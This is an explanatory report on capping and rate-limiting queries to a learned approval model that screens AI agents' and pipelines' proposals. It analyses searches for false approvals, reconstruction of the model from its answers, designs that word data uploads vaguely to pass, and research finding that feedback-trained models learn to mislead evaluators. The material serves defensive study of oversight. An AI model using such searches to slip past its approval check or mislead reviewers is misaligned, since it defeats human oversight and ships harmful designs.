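# Query budgets and rate limits on access to a learned approval model

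## What is a learned approval model, and why limit access to it?

A learned approval model is a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would approve of a proposal. The proposal may be an action that an AI agent is about to take, a design for a product, or an AI system that someone wants to deploy. Developers can run the model as a separate service to which other systems submit their proposals, and no proposal goes ahead unless the model predicts approval. A screened system is an AI system whose proposals, or whose own design, must pass this check. A query is one submission and the model's answer to it.

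Anyone who can submit proposals to the model and read its answers may, with enough queries, find an unacceptable proposal that it approves or collect enough answers to build a copy of it. A cap on queries is an obvious countermeasure, but how much protection it would provide is an open question. Researchers have measured little of this directly on approval models, and most of the relevant evidence comes from information theory, attacks on image classifiers, machine-learning competitions and work on reward models.

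Very simple approval models are part of ordinary agent design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent takes low-risk actions on its own, notifies the user of medium-risk ones and waits for permission before high-risk ones. The thresholds can be based on the user's past behaviour, so that someone who always approves web searches is no longer asked about them. One reason to ask less often is fatigue. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that people who see too many approval prompts start to click "approve" by reflex.

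*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, an experiment on training agents with an overseer's approval of their individual steps. Its learned overseer combines a model that predicts the probability that a step belongs to the intended behaviour with one that predicts the probability that it belongs to a reward hack.

### Drexler's proposal

The ambitious version of the idea comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of task-focused services, some of which develop and test other services. He calls this comprehensive AI services and offers it as an alternative to a single agent with goals of its own. In this scenario, development pipelines do much of the work. These are automated processes that generate, test and select candidate systems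 or designs. They need a way to tell what people would accept, and Drexler thinks explicit rules and direct instructions are inadequate for that.

His answer is to train a model of human approval on what people have already written and filmed. He builds on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that nearly all writing describes what people do and what others think of it. News, court records, advice columns, fiction and moral philosophy could all serve as training data. The model would supply sensible defaults for a task before anyone has spelled out its details, as well as constraints on actions and their side effects.

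Drexler did not expect such a model to be reliable on its own. He said the system should ask people when the model predicts that they would be concerned about a proposal but is uncertain whether they would approve. He also suggested a crowd-sourcing exercise in which participants try to fool the model into wrongly predicting approval, so that developers can train it on those cases. Participants would be doing much the same search that a query cap should slow down, but they would report what they find.

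Even a very good approval model can miss harmful outcomes because, as Drexler points out, predicting whether people would approve of certain events is a different task from predicting the events. If a backup tool will delete files under rare conditions that nobody foresaw, a model that judges the described plan has no basis for predicting disapproval. It is better at catching plans whose intended consequences are bad. Drexler also expects the difficulty of modeling approval to vary greatly with the scope of the task. Criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

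Finally, he argues that separating development from application can protect approval models from harmful feedback loops involving self-modification. This addresses the danger that a system rewrites its own approval model, but the system, or the pipeline that produces it, could still adapt to an approval model that doesn't change.

### The case against human models

In the same year, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that contain no models of people. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the long-term safety of AI. One of their examples of a human model is a highly accurate predictor of people's yes/no approval of described outcomes, so their warning applies directly to Drexler's proposal.

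Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval after a limited look. Suppose that an advanced AI system designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it in a sandbox on invented city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure the developers depends on whether the AI used a model of people. Without one, the designs probably look good because they are good, but an AI that used one may have produced designs fitted in part to the auditors' judgment.

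To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the candidate designs are good and auditors pass 90 percent of the good ones. If the designing system knows about trains but nothing about people, perhaps 10 percent of the bad designs also happen to look good enough to pass. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent. If the system's knowledge of people raises the share of bad designs that pass to 60 percent, that probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent, even though the auditors work just as hard and return the same verdict.

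Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent to the same extent. They compare the system to a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the material. The argument is weaker where people can easily check the quality of a design, since designs that look good to them are then usually good.

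*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that optimising language models for human feedback teaches them to mislead people. Those experiments concern systems trained on feedback, and they do not show what effect a limited number of approvals and rejections would have.

Kumar and Garrabrant give further reasons, which matter less for query limits. A bug in a system that represents human preferences could produce worse outcomes than a bug in one that does not; their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. Accurate knowledge of people also makes it easier to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models is hard to use well, because somebody still has to specify what it should do, and that even abstract tasks contain some information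 about the people who set them.

Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, disagreed in a discussion with Garrabrant, arguing that keeping a system ignorant of people also rules out much of human oversight. When people supervise how a system reasons, and not just its results, the system is likely to learn about them as it learns to satisfy them. Shah thinks such oversight could greatly increase safety, so he considers giving it up a poor bet. He does favour steering AI towards tasks that need little knowledge of people, such as physics and engineering, rather than sales and marketing.

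Some oversight research goes further in the direction that Kumar and Garrabrant warn against. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what evaluators believe about an AI system, because evaluators with false beliefs give unreliable feedback. The paper thus treats better modeling of humans as part of the solution.

### A separate service as a compromise

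Kumar and Garrabrant remark that human modelling is worth doing very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. A separate approval service is an attempt to do both, by giving the approval model as much knowledge of people as its developers can provide and the screened system as little as its task allows. People keep automated oversight, and the system's outputs stay more independent of the people who audit them.

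The running example in this report is a company whose pipeline designs software tools, such as backup programs, file synchronisers and small agents that tidy up servers. The pipeline can submit up to 100 designs a day to an approval model, which predicts whether the company's reviewers would accept each one. Designs the model approves go on to testing, and the reviewers audit a few of them before release.

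This compromise still leaks information about people through the model's answers. Suppose the pipeline submits two versions of a file synchroniser that differ only in that one asks before uploading error logs and the other uploads them silently. The model approves the version that asks and rejects the other. The pipeline now has information about people that none of its engineers put there. If it then favours tools that ask first, that information passes into its later designs, and the reviewers will eventually audit designs that their own predicted preferences helped shape.

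Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered a related scheme and doubted that it would work. The idea was to hide facts about people from AI systems so that they would answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. He thought some leakage was inevitable, because human artefacts reveal how humans think. He also thought that training a system to answer questions already provides enough information to infer how people see the world. More generally, he distrusts methods that depend on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system.

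That last objection applies to a query cap. An operator can replace a stolen password but can't change the facts about what people approve of, so a leak can't be undone. However, Christiano was discussing training, where the number of answers has no cap. With a capped service, how much leaks depends on how many answers the service gives, how much information each one contains, and what the screened system already knew about people.

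### Who asks, and what can go wrong

Queries can come from the screened system at run time, from the development pipeline, or from human operators, and the answers serve a different purpose in each case. For example, an agent that tidies servers might query the approval model before it deletes anything. If the agent has a memory, it can adjust later requests based on earlier refusals.

The pipeline uses answers to choose among candidates, so the information in those answers affects which designs survive, even if no individual design receives an answer. Human operators create a slower feedback loop, because an engineer whose design fails will edit it and try again, or debug the system that produced it. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and say that it biases the whole process towards outputs that fool the audit. They think this pressure is weaker than that of optimisation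 inside the system, partly because it acts less often. That reason is less reassuring for a pipeline with 100 submissions a day, which repeats the outer loop far more often than an engineer would. A cap that counts only one of these sources still lets information through the others.

The cap should prevent both search and reconstruction. Search means looking for false approvals, in which the model approves a proposal that the people whose judgement it predicts would reject on full consideration. The definition requires full consideration because people often approve things without it, and a model that predicted those approvals perfectly would reproduce any mistakes among them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw permission prompts for actions where an AI agent overreached. They approved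 96 of 238 such actions (40 percent) in the condition with the lowest approval rate and 133 of 199 (67 percent) in the condition with the highest.

So the model can give a false approval because it mispredicts people, or because it correctly predicts a hasty judgement. In the audit that follows, careful reviewers have a fair chance of catching an error that only the model makes, but a much poorer chance of catching one that they share with it.

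Searching for designs that an approval model will pass can produce misleading ones without any intent to deceive reviewers. Suppose the model rejects a design because it uploads customer data, and the pipeline generates a dozen variants and keeps those that pass. Some variants no longer upload the data, while others still do but mention it less plainly in their descriptions. Because the pipeline selects only for approval, it will keep both kinds. A deliberate attempt to deceive would aim for the second kind and presumably find it sooner.

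Reconstruction means building a copy of the approval model from its answers. The copy can answer any number of questions outside the cap, and it is itself a human model, which the separation was supposed to keep away from the screened system. Reconstruction usually takes a deliberate effort to collect answers and fit a model to them, but the purpose may be innocent. For example, an engineer who trains a predictor of approval to avoid wasting queries on hopeless designs has begun to reconstruct the model.

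### Budgets, rates and forms of answer

Both threats are familiar in computer security. *Input threats*, part of a guide to AI security from the non-profit foundation OWASP, recommends limiting access to a model to hinder attackers who try to copy it or find inputs that evade it. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, recommends limiting both the total number and the rate of a user's queries.

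A rate limit caps queries per unit of time, so it slows a search without limiting its total number of queries. A query budget caps that total, which limits how much anyone can learn from the answers. OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one a minute, it takes about seven days, which may leave time to detect it. In the running example, a limit of 100 queries a day stretches the same attack to 100 days but still allows 36,500 queries a year. A budget of 5,000 would stop the pipeline after 50 days at full speed, including any legitimate design work, whether or not anyone had noticed an attack.

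The form of the answers matters as well as their number. A label-only answer is either "approve" or "reject"; the literature on attacks calls this the hard-label setting. A score answer gives a number, such as a predicted probability of approval. If a revision raises a design's score from 0.42 to 0.47 and the threshold is 0.50, the scores show that the change helped. With label-only answers, the pipeline receives two rejections and no sign of the improvement. OWASP lists hiding confidence scores among its controls because, it says, many attacks rely on detailed output.

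## How much can each answer reveal?

A label-only answer takes one of two values, while a score answer can take hundreds. Counting these values gives an upper limit on how often a search for false approvals can succeed, whatever method it uses.

### The transcript bound

Suppose a searcher, who may be an engineer or an automated pipeline, submits Q queries and then chooses a proposal. If each answer carries b bits, it has at most 2^b possible values. There are then at most 2^(bQ) possible transcripts, where a transcript is the sequence of answers in order.

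If the searcher follows a deterministic rule, the first query is always the same, and each later query depends only on the answers before it. The final proposal therefore depends only on the transcript. One could list every possible final proposal before the service answers any query, and the list would have at most 2^(bQ) entries.

Now suppose that any fixed proposal has at most probability p of being a false approval. This probability expresses what the searcher does not know about the model, such as which examples its developers trained it on. The search can succeed only if the list contains a false approval, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the separate entries:

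probability of success ≤ 2^(bQ) × p

Random choices don't help the searcher, since the bound holds for every way the coins might fall.

If p is one in a million, a searcher who wants an even chance of success needs 2^(bQ) to be at least 500,000, so the answers must carry at least 19 bits in total. That means at least 19 label-only answers, or 3 answers of 8 bits each. At 100 queries a day, the company's pipeline could collect 19 answers in under five hours.

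This minimum grows slowly as false approvals become rarer. If p falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, it rises only from 19 label-only answers to 39. A budget of 5,000 label-only answers gives a guarantee only if p is below 2^(-5,000), which nobody could hope to show for a real model. But the transcript bound is a minimum, and a real search may need far more queries.

An artificial example shows that a search can reach the minimum. Suppose the pipeline has produced a harmful file synchroniser, and the model wrongly approves it only if 20 details of its description are right, such as whether it says "upload" or "share". Each detail has two versions, so there are 2^20 descriptions, or about a million, and the searcher doesn't know which one works. Suppose each of these details can also decide whether the model approves a harmless design of borderline quality. The searcher can then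 test one detail at a time on harmless designs, find the right version of 19 details with 19 queries, and guess the last.

### When every answer is a rejection

The search becomes much harder if the searcher can only submit versions of the harmful synchroniser. Each wrong description is simply rejected, which rules out only that description. A 50% chance of success then takes 524,288 submissions, half of all the descriptions.

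Suppose every answer before the first false approval is a rejection. The searcher's next query can depend only on earlier answers, and those are all the same, so the searcher is working through a list that was fixed from the start. If each proposal has probability p of being a false approval, the chance that a list of Q proposals contains one is at most Q × p (the list bound). With p at one in a million, the searcher needs at least 500,000 queries for an even chance of finding a false approval, which would take nearly 14 years at 100 a day. A budget of 5,000 queries would limit the chance of finding one to 0.5 percent.

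The two bounds differ so much because the searcher learns nothing about what to try next from a rejection that was certain. Scores remove this protection because they let the searcher distinguish one rejection from another. If each correct detail visibly raised the synchroniser's score, the searcher could submit versions of the harmful design itself and work out the details one by one, in about 20 queries.

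A few approvals of harmless probes are enough to remove it too. Suppose the search stops at its first false approval and receives at most B harmless approvals before then. Before query i there are i − 1 answers, and the number of ways to place j approvals among them is the binomial coefficient C(i − 1, j). Summing over j from 0 to B and over all Q queries gives C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, B + 1) proposals that the searcher might submit. Multiplying by p gives a bound that equals the list bound when B is zero and the transcript bound for label-only answers when B has no limit.

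| Harmless approvals allowed | Fewest queries for an even chance, if p is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 145 |
| 5 | 29 |
| no limit | 19 |

A single harmless approval has such a large effect because it could arrive at any point in the search, and the searcher can act differently depending on when it arrives.

This is a problem for an approval service in ordinary use, which has to approve harmless designs to be useful. The company's pipeline may receive dozens of approvals a day. The same count applies when rejections are rare, so an operator could instead suspend a pipeline after a few rejections. But if the pipeline is suspended at its third rejection, the minimum is still only 145 queries, which take less than two days.

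### A formal version

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) prove a theorem about classifiers that make mistakes when someone alters an input slightly. The theorem has the same form as the transcript bound. The attacker asks the classifier yes/no questions and then, without further access, produces a rule that shifts each input by a small distance. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best rule someone with full knowledge of the classifier could choose.

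Let κ be the highest probability of failure the attacker will tolerate, and let s be the highest probability of success for any single rule fixed in advance. The theorem is that the attacker needs at least log2((1 − κ)/s) queries. If κ is one half and s is one in a million, the minimum is again 19 queries.

The proof represents the attack as a tree. Each branching point is a query, each branch is an answer, and each leaf is a rule that the attacker might end with. Each rule works against at most a fraction s of the classifiers that training could have produced, so an attack that works against a fraction 1 − κ of them needs at least (1 − κ)/s leaves. If each query has two possible answers, the tree must be at least log2((1 − κ)/s) queries deep.

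Głuch and Urbanke give their attacker unlimited computing power, the true labels, the distribution of inputs and the learning algorithm. The attacker lacks only the training set and any random choices made in training. An attacker who also knew these could train an identical classifier and inspect it without making any queries.

Such a secret might be hard to keep with an approval model. Drexler's version would learn largely from published writing, which a searcher can also read. The secrecy would then depend on what the company keeps private, such as its reviewers' past decisions, its selection of texts and its random seeds. A searcher who can guess most of this faces a higher p and needs fewer queries. But real searchers have limited computing power, an advantage for the operator that the theorem doesn't account for.

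Głuch and Urbanke consider two classifiers trained on the same data, which lie on two parallel line segments of length m, with about m training examples on each. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. They prove that to cause a fixed share of the maximum damage, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m. Whether the classifier errs at a given spot depends on the few examples nearby, so a query there reveals almost nothing about errors elsewhere. The second is a linear classifier, and they expect that an attacker could find its dividing line with two binary searches, however large m is.

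The other case is a quadratic neural network, a simple network that has to separate points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so Głuch and Urbanke expect an attack to be possible with on the order of d² queries. They prove a lower bound of order d on the number of queries for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere, and they conjecture that the network's actual errors are at least as hard to exploit.

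Giving an approval model many local quirks, like those of the nearest-neighbour classifier, would probably not protect it against a search for a false approval. The proof concerns an attacker who must exploit errors along the whole length of the segments. Someone looking for a false approval needs only one error, and because the errors are scattered everywhere, they could presumably find one with a number of queries that does not grow with m. Developers also want an approval model to generalise from its examples in a regular way, and regular boundaries take few queries to map.

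Głuch and Urbanke also show that more accurate classifiers can be harder to attack, provided no input is much more likely to be misclassified than the average one. If the error rate is 2^(-k), an attack needs at least a number of queries proportional to k. The gain is again logarithmic, so halving the error rate adds about one query to the minimum.

### Labels, rounding and noise

The simplest way for an operator to reduce what each answer reveals is to return labels instead of scores. A score with five decimal places can take about 100,000 values and carries almost 17 bits, so 2 scores are enough to pass the 19-bit minimum. Rounding to one decimal place leaves 11 values, or about 3.5 bits, and raises the minimum number of answers to 6. Returning only labels raises it to 19. It also restores the list bound wherever the searcher has no harmless probes to submit, which matters more than the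 difference between 6 and 19 answers.

Hiding the scores hurts honest users, because an engineer no longer learns that a rejected design nearly passed. The company could let reviewers see the scores and explain rejections in words, but their explanations would also reveal information, probably more than a score does.

The service can make each answer less informative by adding random noise to the score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a searcher cannot reliably tell 0.42 from 0.47 with one query each. But if the noise is independent, the searcher can submit each design 100 times and average the scores, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and makes the difference clear. The operator can prevent this by storing the answer to each design and returning it for every repeat submission. The searcher may then make a trivial change to the design, such as moving a comma, so the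 service also has to recognise designs that are nearly the same.

Adding noise to the approval decision itself is dangerous. If the service randomly turns 1 percent of rejections into approvals, a searcher who submits 69 slightly different copies of an unacceptable design has an even chance of getting at least one approved. Random errors should therefore only turn approvals into rejections, and the company has to accept that some good designs will be rejected.

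A defender can also build randomness into the model. Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomised wrapper that works with any accurate classifier and guarantees that an attacker needs a minimum number of queries, while at most doubling the error rate. The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows and as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to inputs. A pipeline can rewrite a software design from scratch, so it is hard to see what the corresponding limit on changes would be.

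It is also harder to count how much noisy answers reveal. An operator might estimate the average number of bits per answer and cap the total, but an average can hide rare answers that reveal a lot. Suppose the service usually returns nothing useful but one time in 20 prints all 20 details of the successful description. It leaks one bit on average, yet the searcher's chance of success is at least 5 percent. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) contains a general result of this kind, in which a bound on average information guarantees only that a very unlikely event stays somewhat unlikely.

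Maximal leakage is a safer measure. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses it to bound how much answers can raise the probability of any bad event. The bound replaces the number of transcripts with the exponential of the leakage, which is smaller if the answers are noisy. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) shows that limits on the leakage of each step give a limit for the whole sequence, so operators could keep a running total.

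### Holdout sets and description length

Statisticians face a similar problem when they set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to check findings from the rest. The check is reliable the first time, but if they keep adjusting their models in response to the results, the models start to fit chance patterns in the holdout set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 attributes of random noise and labels chosen by coin toss. A simulated analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, keeps attributes that correlate with the label in both sets, and combines 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the holdout set is over 63 percent, although no classifier can beat 50 percent on fresh data.

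The description-length argument applies the transcript bound to data. Suppose everything the analyst has seen so far could take at most N different values, and for each fixed value the next step would give a misleading result with probability at most β. Then the probability of a misleading result is at most N × β, even if the analyst chose that step after seeing the earlier results. Shorter answers make N smaller, which lowers this bound.

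Dwork and colleagues use this in a procedure called SparseValidate, which answers yes/no questions about the holdout set. It has one budget for all questions and a smaller one for "yes" answers, and it stops when either runs out. If the analyst may ask m questions and receive at most B yeses, the number of possible transcripts grows roughly as m^B instead of 2^m, the same count as in the table of harmless approvals. SparseValidate works well when the analyst expects almost every answer to be "no".

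Their other procedure, Thresholdout, compares a figure from the training data with the same figure from the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst gets back only the training figure and learns only that it holds up. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout figure with some noise added, and the budget shrinks by one. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment where the data were pure noise, Thresholdout stopped the simulated analyst from overfitting.

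An approval service could give the pipeline a crude predictor of approval and count a query against the budget only when the real model disagrees with the predictor. Most legitimate work would then use none of the budget. But the predictor is itself a model of humans, and the pipeline could query it without limit.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the description-length idea to machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions for examples whose correct labels the organiser keeps hidden, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of those examples. Participants can use these scores to fit the hidden labels instead of solving the task. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, tried to prevent this mainly by limiting how often people could submit and, to some extent, by rounding the scores.

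The Ladder changes when a participant receives a new score. The score is a loss between 0 and 1, so lower is better, and the organiser chooses a margin η in advance. For each submission, the mechanism does the following:

1. It computes the loss on the hidden labels.
2. If the loss is more than η below the best loss announced so far, it announces the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and records it as the best.
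3. Otherwise it repeats the old best loss.

With a margin of 0.01 and a best loss of 0.30, submissions with true losses of 0.295 and 0.45 both get the answer 0.30. A submission with a true loss of 0.284 gets 0.28.

The announced loss can improve only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so a record of the whole transcript needs only to list when each improvement came and the new value. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most (1/η + 2) × log2(4t/η) bits for t submissions. For 5,000 submissions and a margin η of 0.01, that is about 2,100 bits, while recording 5,000 ordinary scores rounded to the same margin would take about 33,000.

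With k submissions and n hidden labels, the best loss the Ladder announces differs from the true best loss by at most an amount of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. With Kaggle's mechanism, the error can grow as the square root of k/n. If 4,000 labels are hidden and the number of submissions rises from 40 to 4,000, that square root grows tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by about 11 percent. No mechanism can guarantee an error of smaller order than the square root of log(k)/n, which leaves some room to improve on the Ladder's bound.

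Blum and Hardt test the Ladder against a "boosting attack". The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that happen to score better than one half, and takes a majority vote among them for each example. Each one agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The result scores well on the leaderboard but is useless on other data.

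In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 labels. Kaggle's mechanism, which rounded scores to five decimal places, gave a strongly biased score to the attack's final vote, which did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Such rounding is far too fine to help, because chance alone moves a score on 4,000 labels by around 0.01. A version of the Ladder that sets its own margin stayed within the error expected from chance, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it.

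The Ladder did little harm to honest participants. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through it, the top ten changed only by a few swaps between neighbouring or nearly neighbouring places. But if the mechanism keeps a separate best score for each team, it relies on each team using only one account.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later found a better attack. Random submissions soon stop beating the record, so the Ladder stops giving the attacker new information. An attacker who already knows some of the labels can use them to shift each submission's loss close to the record, so that each submission has a new chance of beating it. Hardt proposes a noisy version of the Ladder whose error shrinks faster as the number of hidden labels, n, grows. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or about 0.05 for 4,000 labels, mostly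 neutralised a majority-vote attack.

An approval service could give a pipeline this kind of feedback on its designs, reporting a new score only when a design is a clear improvement. But it would still have to approve or reject each design the company wants to use, and those decisions would reveal information that the Ladder does not count.

### Where the analogy fails

Even the Ladder's 2,100 bits are far more than the 19 that could be enough to find a one-in-a-million false approval. The Ladder works for competitions because the organiser knows how p depends on the amount of data. For a submission fixed in advance, the probability that its score on n hidden labels is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). With 300,000 labels and ε at 0.05, this bound is negligible even when multiplied by 2^2,100. Organisers can safely allow more answers by collecting more labels.

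No such formula gives p for an approval model. In a competition, the hidden labels are a random sample from the population that defines the true score, so the only errors are sampling errors, which become dangerous only when participants adapt to them. An approval model can have systematic errors before anyone queries it. Suppose its training data contained few complaints about technical products, and it approves any tool that describes its uploads as "telemetry". If a searcher suspects this and submits such a tool, the probability of a false approval is close to one, so the first query will almost certainly succeed, and rounding, noise and query caps cannot prevent it.

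The missing number is also hard to find by testing. If the company's reviewers collected a million unacceptable designs at random and the model rejected them all, that would show only that false approvals are rare on average. But both bounds require p to cover every fixed proposal, including the one a well-informed searcher would try first.

The Ladder would fit better one step earlier, when the company develops the approval model. Suppose reviewers judge 4,000 randomly chosen designs and the company keeps their verdicts hidden from its engineers. The engineers could then use the Ladder to compare many versions of the model against these verdicts and still get a reliable estimate of how often the best version agrees with the reviewers. The estimate would reflect any hasty judgements the reviewers made, and it would hold only for designs like those in the sample. Once a pipeline starts selecting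 designs to submit for approval, those designs will no longer resemble a random sample, and the estimate may be much too optimistic for them.

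## How many queries does ordinary selection need to produce a false approval?

The transcript bound applies to any searcher, however capable. A pipeline that wasn't built to look for false approvals can still produce them by submitting many designs and keeping the ones that pass or score best.

### Independent submissions

Suppose the company's pipeline generates designs without regard to earlier answers, and let p now stand for the share of its submissions that are both unacceptable and approved. Each submission avoids being a false approval with probability 1 − p. If the submissions are independent, the chance that at least one of Q submissions is a false approval is

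1 − (1 − p)^Q

If each submission has a 1 percent chance of being falsely approved, a day's 100 submissions have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false approval. If the chance per submission is 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one is about 1 percent over a day, 39 percent over a budget of 5,000 queries, and 97 percent over a year at 100 submissions a day.

The share p depends on both the pipeline and the approval model. If 10 percent of the designs are unacceptable and the model approves one in ten of those, p is 1 percent. Reducing p to 0.01 percent with the same pipeline would require a model that approves only one in 1,000 of the unacceptable designs. If only 1 percent of the pipeline's designs were unacceptable, a model that approves one in 100 of those would be enough.

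In this simple case, a cap on queries doesn't change the share of approved designs that are unacceptable. Suppose that on a typical day the model approves 80 of 90 acceptable designs and one of ten unacceptable ones. One in 81 approved designs is then a false approval. Halving the number of queries halves both the false approvals and the useful output, so it helps only if the reviewers can then audit a larger share of the remaining designs.

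Real submissions are rarely independent. If the designs come in batches of ten near-copies that pass or fail together, 100 submissions amount to ten independent draws, and at p = 1 percent the chance of any false approval falls from 63 percent to just under 10. But the false approvals then arrive ten at a time, so the average is still one a day. Reworking rejected designs until they pass raises p, because it fills the later submissions with designs that started out unacceptable. A search that learns from the answers can raise p much further.

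### Best-of-n selection

If the model returns scores, the pipeline can generate n candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-n selection, and it uses n queries per design.

Researchers measure how strongly such a procedure selects by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unselected distribution. They take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each design, then average over the designs actually kept. The result is in nats.

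To find the divergence for best-of-n, replace each score by its rank u, a number between 0 and 1, so that a design with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90 percent of designs. Without selection, u is spread evenly. The highest of n ranks has density n × u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the highest of n, ln u averages −1/n, and the result is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

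Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better one's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when outputs rarely repeat. If no design has a probability above one in a million, the paper's result implies an error below 0.02 nats at n = 100.

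Cutting the cap from 1,000 candidates to 100 therefore removes only about 2.3 nats of selection pressure and leaves 3.6. Most of the benefit of selection also comes from the first few candidates. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n beats a single unselected output with probability at most n/(n + 1), a limit that already reaches 91 percent for ten candidates.

Whether 2.3 nats matters depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the largest error among 1,000 designs is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 among 100, so the tighter cap makes little difference. But suppose a fraction p of designs, 1 in 10,000, are unacceptable and get near-perfect scores. Selection keeps such a design whenever one is among the candidates, so the chance of a false approval is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 100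 then reduces that chance from 9.5 percent to 1 percent.

Label-only answers limit selection in another way. A pipeline that submits designs until one passes ends up with a random draw from the approved designs, no matter how many it tried. The divergence is ln(1/a), where a is the share of designs the model approves. With 81 percent approved, as in the example above, that is 0.21 nats, and further queries do not increase it. This protection disappears if the pipeline ranks the approved designs by its own measure, such as speed, and the unacceptable ones tend to be faster.

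### When more candidates make the result worse

The closest relatives of approval models that researchers have studied in this way are reward models, which predict how people would rate the outputs of a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements. Because human ratings are expensive, a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Gao and his co-authors trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected outputs by their proxy scores, and looked up the gold scores of the outputs they had selected. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve was

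gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted a later experiment that went up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, but past the peak the gain declines slowly as candidates are added. If the peak is at n = 100, the best of ten candidates already has 86 percent of the peak gain, the best of 1,000 still has 92 percent, and the gain reaches zero only at about five million. On this evidence, setting a cap somewhat too high would reduce average quality only slightly.

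Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is noise, since a top-scoring design has usually been lucky as well as good. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's error has one of 0.5, and both are normally distributed, then 80 percent of a top-scoring design's lead is real. More selection still helps in that case, so this noise alone doesn't make quality fall. They think quality falls mainly because selected outputs become unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true when answers get very long.

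They also warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the setup leaves out any gap between people's labels and what people really want. Many false approvals could come from that gap.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates, and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. Their theory gives two limits on the average gain in quality. With σ as the standard deviation of quality, K as the divergence, M as the number of comparisons and r as the share of possible outputs that suit a given task, the gain is at most

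- σ × √(2K), because of limited selection
- σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2rM)), because of limited data

Once K passes roughly ln(rM), further selection can't add much and may do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this threshold by about 2.3 nats, the same amount by which a tenfold tighter cap lowers K. If the theory held for the company's approval model, ten times as many reviewer verdicts would let the company allow roughly ten times as many candidates before average quality suffered.

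The measured peaks fit the predicted growth with the square root of ln M well. For the smallest proxy, growth with ln M fits almost equally well, and both fit far better than growth with M or its square root. However, Aouad and colleagues measure average quality, which one disastrous design in 10,000 hardly changes.

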